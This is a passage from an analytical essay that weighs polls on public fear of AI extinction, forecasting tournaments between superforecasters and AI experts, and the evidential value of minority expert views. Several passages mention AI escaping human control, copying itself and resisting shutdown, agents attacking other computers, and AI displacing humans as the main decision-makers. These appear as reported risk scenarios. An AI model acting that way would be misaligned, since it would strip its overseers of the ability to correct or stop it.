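| Fox News | February–March 2026 | Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans | 52% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
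| Quinnipiac | Published September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest. Some of that difference is easy to explain, since people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. The gap between 53% and 27% is more surprising, because both polls asked whether the outcome was likely. The Argument's poll was also the later of the two, and AI had become more capable in the months between them.

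The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, but that probably can't explain a 26-point gap. Some people may choose "somewhat likely" when they only mean that something could happen. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct", and some respondents may have been thinking of a ruined society with many survivors. The two polls differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

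Small changes in a question's wording don't always affect the answers. In 2023, YouGov tried different versions of a question about AI ending the human race, and the level of concern barely changed. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction in that research.

Some people have both hopes and fears about AI. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 60% of respondents in the Yahoo and YouGov poll expected AI to solve complex problems. Since 53% expected it to destroy humanity, at least 13% must have expected both. And 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control, so some people evidently think that humanity could lose control of AI and survive.

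### Polling in an alarming week

Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei called for slower development and finished them the day after Trump called the danger a hoax. Coxon had resigned the week before. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People usually fear a danger more when it is prominent in the news, so Politico's figures may be higher than they would have been in a month with less coverage.

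However, the week's news can't have created the fear, because a majority already thought in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), an opinion column, calls the Politico result "quite a sea change in less than a year", citing a December 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly divided over data centres. Comparing the two results can't show that opinion changed, because wanting a data centre is a different matter from expecting the end of the world.

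Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better measure of changes in opinion. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September sample was 1,277 people, and if August's was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly 4 points. So a month of resignations and warnings from company heads had little visible effect on people's general opinion of AI, though it may have changed what they think about extinction.

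YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

### Believing it and giving it priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of the sample thought AI would probably cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue.

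That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% (4 out of 73) put AI in their top two. These figures are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

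How pollsters ask about priorities makes a big difference too:

- About 80% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, that the Los Angeles Times published in October 2026. Respondents could call any number of goals important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.
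- Just over a third of people put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, in a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries that GZERO Media (2026) described in June. That was more than named immigration or energy security.
- Only 6% of American voters chose AI when The Argument limited them to two issues.

A campaigner who cites the first figure and a politician who cites the last can both be quoting accurately. The last figure is more relevant to an election, where candidates compete on a few issues and even a voter who cares about all of them has to decide which matter most.

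Voters who say AI could kill them may give the risk so little priority for the same reasons as the AI researchers in the UCL survey, few of whom named extinction as their main worry. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may have just picked a plausible answer to a question they had never considered.

Most people also keep using the technology. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a chatbot isn't necessarily inconsistent with worrying about extinction, since one person's decision to stop would do nothing to prevent it.

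### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In 2023 YouGov asked Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The original question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, and 69% said yes. YouGov then tested three versions of the question, only one of which mentioned the leaders, and support was between 58% and 61% for each. So the leaders' endorsement doesn't seem to have persuaded many people. But the poll asked about a policy, so it doesn't show whether the leaders' alarm made anyone think extinction more likely.

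Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments showed that reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry more about it, but the experiments varied the message, not who gave it. Researchers have studied expert agreement much more thoroughly in climate change, which is only an analogy here. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues randomly assigned some of 10,527 people to read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and compared them with people who hadn't read the message.

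Reading the message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. Their worry about climate change rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance, and their support for public action hardly changed. A randomly chosen person who had read the message would give a higher estimate of agreement than a randomly chosen person who had not about 63% of the time, but would be more worried only about 51% of the time. Telling people that 88% of scientists also consider climate change a crisis had no further effect.

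People can therefore learn what experts think without becoming much more afraid. The message worked better on those who hadn't heard it before. The same may be true for AI, since few members of the public have probably seen a survey of AI researchers. But AI researchers disagree, so an accurate message would have to report a wide range of estimates. That range might frighten someone who had assumed the chance was zero and reassure someone among the 17% who think destruction is almost certain.

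A fairly cheap experiment could directly test whether the source of a warning affects how many people believe it. Researchers could show the same warning to three random groups, attributing it to the head of an AI company in one, an employee who had resigned in another, and a professor with no ties to the industry in the third. A fourth group could read the warning with no name attached. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than 4 or 5 percentage points in the share who believed it would be unlikely to arise by chance.

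Political leaders are probably an important influence too, though the evidence is mixed. In the Fox News poll, 58% of Republicans were very or extremely concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of voters overall. In September, after Trump had dismissed the danger, only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These polls do not establish that Republicans followed Trump, because the questions were different and YouGov's repeated question shows conservatives no less worried than in 2023. Liberals may have become more worried because they now associate AI with Trump, who promotes it.

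### How the public differs from the experts

Experts and the public expect very different things from AI in ordinary life. Drawing on surveys by the Pew Research Center and others, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI finds wide gaps on jobs, the economy and healthcare, with experts generally more hopeful.

The public's and researchers' views on extinction are harder to compare, because pollsters ask the public to rate the risk in words and AI Impacts asks researchers for percentages. Similar shares of both groups seem sceptical. About a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 Expert Survey gave a probability of 1% or less, and 22% of Americans in the Politico poll saw a very small risk or none.

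In a YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Only 26% of the researchers gave a probability of 25% or more, so at most 26% can think extinction more likely than not, and the true share is probably much lower. Unless many Americans use "somewhat likely" for chances well below half, the public is more pessimistic than the researchers. Someone who wants to defer to the researchers therefore can't assume that public opinion reflects their views.

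### Fear ahead of experience

Neil Chilson, a sceptic who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, sees in the Politico poll a familiar "tech panic", in which people fear what a new technology might do later though it has done little harm so far. He points out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents used AI rarely or never. According to Dima, Chilson said that "for now, fear is running faster than experience" and that he expects experience to catch up.

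Some of the evidence supports him. In the Fox News poll, voters from households with incomes under $50,000 were among the least likely to find AI useful and the most likely to fear that it would take control. But young people don't fit his explanation. CBS News has found that they use AI more than older people and say they understand it better, yet in the AP-NORC poll those under 30 were more concerned about the speed of its development than those over 60. Liberals also became much more worried between 2023 and 2026, while AI became far more common.

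Using AI might reassure people without giving them much evidence about extinction. A chatbot that writes a good cover letter is about as likely in a world where much stronger systems will escape control as in one where they won't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Chilson's argument is better suited to fears about things people can see for themselves, such as whether AI makes their work worse.

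Others doubt the warnings because they distrust the people giving them, or because they worry more about what humans will do with AI. Quinnipiac found Americans much more worried that people would use AI to harm others than that AI itself would threaten humanity. A person can worry more about misuse without dismissing the threat from AI itself.

### What a worried majority is evidence of

PJ Media's column points out that majorities once supported eugenics and forced sterilisation. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* agrees, from the other side of politics, that majority opinion is not a good guide to what is true here. Both are right, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers. Most of the public's alarm comes from the same few warnings, which an outsider has already heard.

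Suppose a majority of the public would be worried in 65% of cases where the danger is real and 60% of cases where it isn't, because alarming interviews attract viewers either way. The likelihood ratio is 65 ÷ 60, or about 1.08, so a poll showing a worried majority would raise a 10% probability that the danger is real to only about 10.7%. A calm public would also be weak evidence of safety.

The public has more authority on how much risk is acceptable, which depends on values as well as facts. Didier Coeurnelle of PauseAI Belgium, a group that campaigns for a halt, told reporters that nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding. The comparison depends on Hubinger's estimate of 10%, which neither Coeurnelle nor the public can check. But people need no technical knowledge to say that such a risk, if it exists, is too high, or that they would give up some economic growth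 to reduce it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. In Canada and Britain, 53% told Public First they would accept their country falling behind for the sake of safety.

Public opinion can also affect the danger, since governments are more likely to restrict AI if voters demand it. Most voters want AI kept under control, but only 6% put it among their top two issues, so a politician may decide that doing nothing will lose very few votes.

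## Forecasting records of the worried and the sceptical

In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Three years later, the experts' predictions of AI progress had proved more accurate, though neither group had predicted it well. The experts' better record is useful evidence that they understand the pace of AI better, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction.

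### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Carla gives an 80% chance of rain and Dev gives 60%. If it rains, Carla scores 0.04 and Dev 0.16. If it stays dry, Carla scores 0.64 and Dev 0.36. It takes many days to tell which of them is better. If it rains on eight out of ten such days, Carla has the lower average (0.16 against 0.20), and if it rains on six, Dev does (0.24 against 0.28).

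Nobody can build up a record like this on extinction, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. We would also learn very little from survival about which group was right. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of being right.

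Betting on human extinction is awkward because nobody could collect their winnings after it happened. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky partly solved this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If Caplan wins, he will have beaten someone who expected the end before then, but the result won't count against people who expect it in 2060.

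### A tournament about the end of the world

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal from March 2022, called for a new generation of forecasting tournaments to deal with these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October that year. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning.

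The institute couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so it offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for accurate answers to short-term questions. On long-term questions, participants also predicted the other participants' answers and earned more the closer they came, a method called reciprocal scoring. In theory, a person who expects others to think carefully will do best by working out what careful thought would conclude, but a person can also do well just by knowing the others' opinions.

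Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

| What AI might cause | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

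Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction questions, so their figures are rough, but the gap between the two groups is nearly eightfold by 2100 and much wider for earlier dates. Both groups might have given lower figures if the institute had asked for odds of "1 in X", as the college graduates did when asked that way.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the danger. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters predicted others' answers better than experts did only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because many of them know each other and have discussed forecasts for years.

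Although the two groups gave different probabilities, both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

### Four months of argument

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of events proving them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

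The pattern in the forecasts fits that explanation, but there is a simpler one, which is that people who expect the danger to come from future machines should give extreme forecasts only for later dates. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, although superforecasters may also misjudge people outside their circle.

The discussions weren't ideal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. They had some reason for this suspicion, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*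 (2026) reports that people have historically tended to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they made the forecast.

The experts weren't a random sample either. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists take the danger of AI unusually seriously, so some of the gap between the groups probably existed before they signed up. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

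### What the experts got right

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
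| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The results surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more than the experts. The likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is between 2 and 4 for each test. Multiplying the four ratios to get about 65 would be a serious mistake, because the tests aren't independent. The rapid improvement of language models raised the scores on all of them. An outsider should treat the four results as closer to one surprise, with a ratio of perhaps 3 or 4.

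The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. They expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In each field, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Their better record on AI may therefore not reflect any special insight into it.

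Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

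The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about existential risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term dangers were all close to zero, so an outsider who followed only the best forecasters would find about the same range of opinions. With only thirty-eight questions, the institute could have missed a weak relationship, but it probably would have found a strong one.

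There is also little evidence that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasts about 2100. The Hindustan Times describes research from 2015 in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but 300 days is only about 1% of the time between the tournament and 2100. The longest tests cover decades and slower-changing subjects. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, assessed forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997, some of them reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, so there is no general rule about which kind of forecaster to trust.

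### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive debate. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who doubted the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and talking, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical worried participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

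Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Both also thought AI would probably exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. These sceptics don't fit the popular picture of a sceptic as someone who thinks AI is mostly hype.

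The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an independent evaluator, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a demonstration would persuade them more than theoretical arguments had. The worried group would become less worried if AI had not shown this ability by 2030. But on average, the participants expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

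It would be very strange if both sides expected one question to settle the matter. Suppose a worried participant at 20% thinks there is an even chance that evaluators will find the ability. If finding it would raise her estimate to 25%, then not finding it has to lower it to 15%, since otherwise she should already have a different estimate. She can expect the result to change her estimate, but she can't expect it to lower her estimate on average. The two groups also found different questions most informative. The worried group's were mostly about research into giving AI the right aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seizing power. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are closer to what the sceptics asked to see than anything available in 2023, though attacking other computers isn't the same as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

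The groups disagreed much more about the coming decades than about the next few years. The median date for AI replacing people as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics put the chance of disaster over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Disaster here included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, as well as extinction. Many sceptics expect the trouble to come after 2100, so their figures for 2100 alone can make them seem to consider AI safe.

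The worried participants were recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so they were probably more worried than most AI experts. In the discussion under the results, one reader said that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. Long chains of reasoning about the future do often go wrong, as Nate Silver's did about Trump's nomination. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions where assuming slow change works well, and the two sides disagree about whether that assumption works for AI.

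### The monthly panel and two disputed headlines

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a fixed group about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this as a way to track the beliefs of experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel has more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, and repeated surveys of the same people can show who changes their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of how much AI will change society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The superforecasters now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than the experts do, with a median date of 2047 against 2050. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected slower progress than the experts.

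Even the revised forecasts look slow. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That also looks cautious after the many AI results in mathematics in 2026.

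The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if rapidly. Panelists on both sides thought rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

In one of the panel's first results, the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this description because the question asked which of three scenarios would match reality *best*, and a person might choose the rapid one as the nearest match without expecting everything in it to happen.

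*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, described a second, more serious problem. The panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote may think her chance of winning is only 5%. Similarly, an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is very unlikely. The institute accepted both points and now reports the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. An outsider shouldn't use that figure as a probability, but the mistake doesn't affect the panel's other questions.

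The other dispute was about emphasis. In February 2026 the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on AI forecasting, because they expected AI to beat their own score on the ForecastBench test by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033). Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this left out their reasons. Many thought AI would win partly because the test has many questions on weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the full report contains these caveats.

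AI then improved faster than any of the three groups had expected. In July, the institute announced that AI was statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September. It is unclear whether these systems could forecast extinction well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody yet knows how well their success carries over to unusual questions, which is also true of human forecasters.

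### Individual records

Yudkowsky's early forecasts are the ones critics mention most, but people on both sides have made predictions that we can now check.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology transforms the world by 2010 and probably kills everyone | It didn't |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His small team's AI surpasses people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
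| Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train them |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Training a model costs over $100 million, and the US restricts exports of AI chips | Both happened within a few years |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold for AI by 2025 | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
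| LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Chatbots could answer this within about a year |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is "hitting a wall" | Far more capable models followed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events | AI was level with the best forecasters by mid-2026 |

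In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, cited the first two forecasts in a post called *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, because he thought many people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. He also pointed to a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky had expected a sudden leap by a small project without much computing power, whereas progress has come from large companies with enormous data centres. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been about 20 when he made the earliest forecasts, that he had disowned them long ago, and that a list of only his failures doesn't show how accurate his forecasts have been overall.

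A forecast from 1999 is poor evidence of how someone reasons at 42, but a confident prediction that the world would end by 2010 is relevant when the same person confidently predicts its end again. The Olympiad forecast is better evidence because it is recent and includes a probability. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who is less pessimistic, gave 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71, Christiano's is 0.85, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95. Yudkowsky did best of the three, although he too thought the event unlikely. One question can't establish that he is the best forecaster.

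The sceptics' apparent mistakes need the same care. LeCun used his example to illustrate a general claim, that text doesn't contain enough information about the physical world, and one correct answer from a chatbot to a famous question doesn't refute that claim. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, also complained that language models make things up, and they still do. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast hasn't strictly failed, since matching the best people isn't meaningfully outperforming them, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2025. De Neufville handled a similar mistake well. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later he said plainly that they were close. He also works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so his new view serves his interests better than the old one did.

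In this small and unsystematic selection, the worried tended to expect developments too early and the sceptics too late, so which side looks better depends a lot on the period. Someone who always bet against dramatic progress would have won nearly every time from 1999 to about 2012, but would have lost badly since 2020. A fairer comparison would need probability forecasts on questions that neither side had chosen in hindsight, as in the tournament.

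### From capabilities to extinction

If the worried have been more accurate about AI's recent progress, an outsider has reason to trust them more on the first two parts of the claim, that people can build machines far more capable than themselves and will do so soon. The record contains very little evidence about whether anyone could control such machines or whether losing control would be fatal.

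For example, Ben's invented estimates for the steps multiplied to 5%. If the progress of 2026 made him certain that people will build far more capable AI within 30 years, his first two steps, which concern capabilities, would rise to 100%. His total would only double, to 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). The same certainty would raise Ana's total from 22% to 29%, still about three times his.

Real forecasters gave similar answers. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Agreeing about the arrival of human-level AI would therefore narrow the gap between the groups from roughly ninefold to sixfold. The superforecasters' estimate grew by more than Ben's, partly because they had started with more doubt that such AI would arrive.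 Speed can also affect the later steps, since people with five years to learn how to control a system will probably do worse than people with fifty.

A failed forecast should reduce an outsider's trust in a sceptic most when the sceptic's reassurance depended on it. Someone who said that AI was safe because language models would never reason has lost the main reason for that conclusion. But another AI medal in mathematics does little to weaken the case of someone who expected such progress and thinks engineers can manage it, as the sceptics in the paired study largely did. Similarly, having correctly predicted AI's exam scores doesn't show that the worried are right about whether AI can be controlled.

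The tournament's next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will deserve considerably more trust about timing. METR's tests for models that copy themselves and resist shutdown would be more useful than this question for judging the risk of extinction, because they bear directly on whether people can control AI.

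## What being in the minority shows

We can't treat a view's unpopularity as evidence for or against it unless we know how often unpopular views of that kind turn out to be right. Critics of the warnings about AI have often argued that the warnings must be false because almost no expert believes them, and defenders like to reply that people laughed at Galileo too. Neither argument works without that information.

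A minority view is one that most qualified people in a field reject or ignore. The 2024 Expert Survey suggests that the belief that AI poses a serious risk is no longer a minority view. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction still is, but the belief that the risk is negligible is also a minority view among the survey's respondents.

### Rejecting a claim and never looking at it

Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then learns that almost no expert believes it. If experts have examined the claim, the chance of finding so little support might be 90% if the claim is false and only 5% if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 5 ÷ 90, or 1/18, and the outsider's 10% falls to about 0.6%. If no expert has examined the claim, almost none will believe it whether or not it is true. The chance of finding so little support might then be 95% if the claim is false and 90%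 if it is true, and the 10% falls only to 9.5%.

Most AI researchers in the 2000s had never studied the warnings, so their disbelief was weak evidence. The 2009 AAAI panel discussed them, so its skepticism is stronger evidence.

It also matters which experts have examined the question. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that people should nearly always prefer the consensus of experts to their own judgement, but it describes a case that is awkward for this view. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that anyone could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said it was possible. Lewis suggests asking whether members of either group changed their minds after talking to the other, and which group persuaded people who had access to both. The American and German governments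 both sided with the physicists.

He also mentions astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about how much acceleration a rocket would need, but they were not experts on whether anyone could produce it. Machine-learning researchers may likewise be right about today's models without being experts on whether people could control much stronger ones.

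### What the comparison with Galileo leaves out

Being laughed at is not evidence of being right. If scientists ridicule 80% of the dissenters who are right and 95% of those who are wrong, ridicule has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, so it should make an outsider slightly less confident that the dissenter is right.

People who turn out to be wrong also compare themselves to persecuted heroes. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* describes how people who deny that HIV causes AIDS say the establishment discredited the virologist Peter Duesberg for dissenting. Thabo Mbeki, who consulted such dissenters as South Africa's president, suggested that an earlier age would have treated them as heretics. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* puts the avoidable deaths that followed at 330,000.

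Lewis points out that amateurs and mavericks have sometimes been right when the experts were wrong, but far more of them have been wrong. Even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus seem to him like venture capitalists, who do better than chance but still lose most of their bets.

### One thousand alarms

Suppose dissenters in various fields have raised 1,000 alarms and 10 were right, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that some mark of quality, such as a good answer to every published objection, appears in 80% of the right alarms and 10% of the wrong ones.

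| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All alarms | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Alarms with the mark | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

The mark multiplies the odds that an alarm is right by 8, yet more than nine in ten of the alarms that have it are still wrong, because there were so many more wrong alarms to begin with.

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has a complete list of past alarms. Books and lectures are a poor substitute for one, since dissenters who were right make better stories. If people remember 8 of the 10 correct alarms and 8 of the 990 false ones, they will think dissenters are right half the time.

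The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only one alarm in 1,000 is right, an alarm with the mark has a 0.8% chance of being right, and if one in ten is right, it has a 47% chance. An outsider could compare the AI warnings with past predictions that the world was about to end. All of those were wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to count it. She could also compare them with senior scientists' warnings about dangers in their own fields, which have been right much more often. Neither comparison is clearly the right one, so anyone who uses a base rate for AI should say where it came from.

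It would also be a mistake to count several marks separately if they tend to occur together. Two independent marks, each with a ratio of 8, would raise a probability of 1% to 39%. If the second mark nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost no evidence.

### Szilard and the moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". That autumn Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of a way to do it. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the number of reactions would keep doubling.

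People who warn about AI like this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

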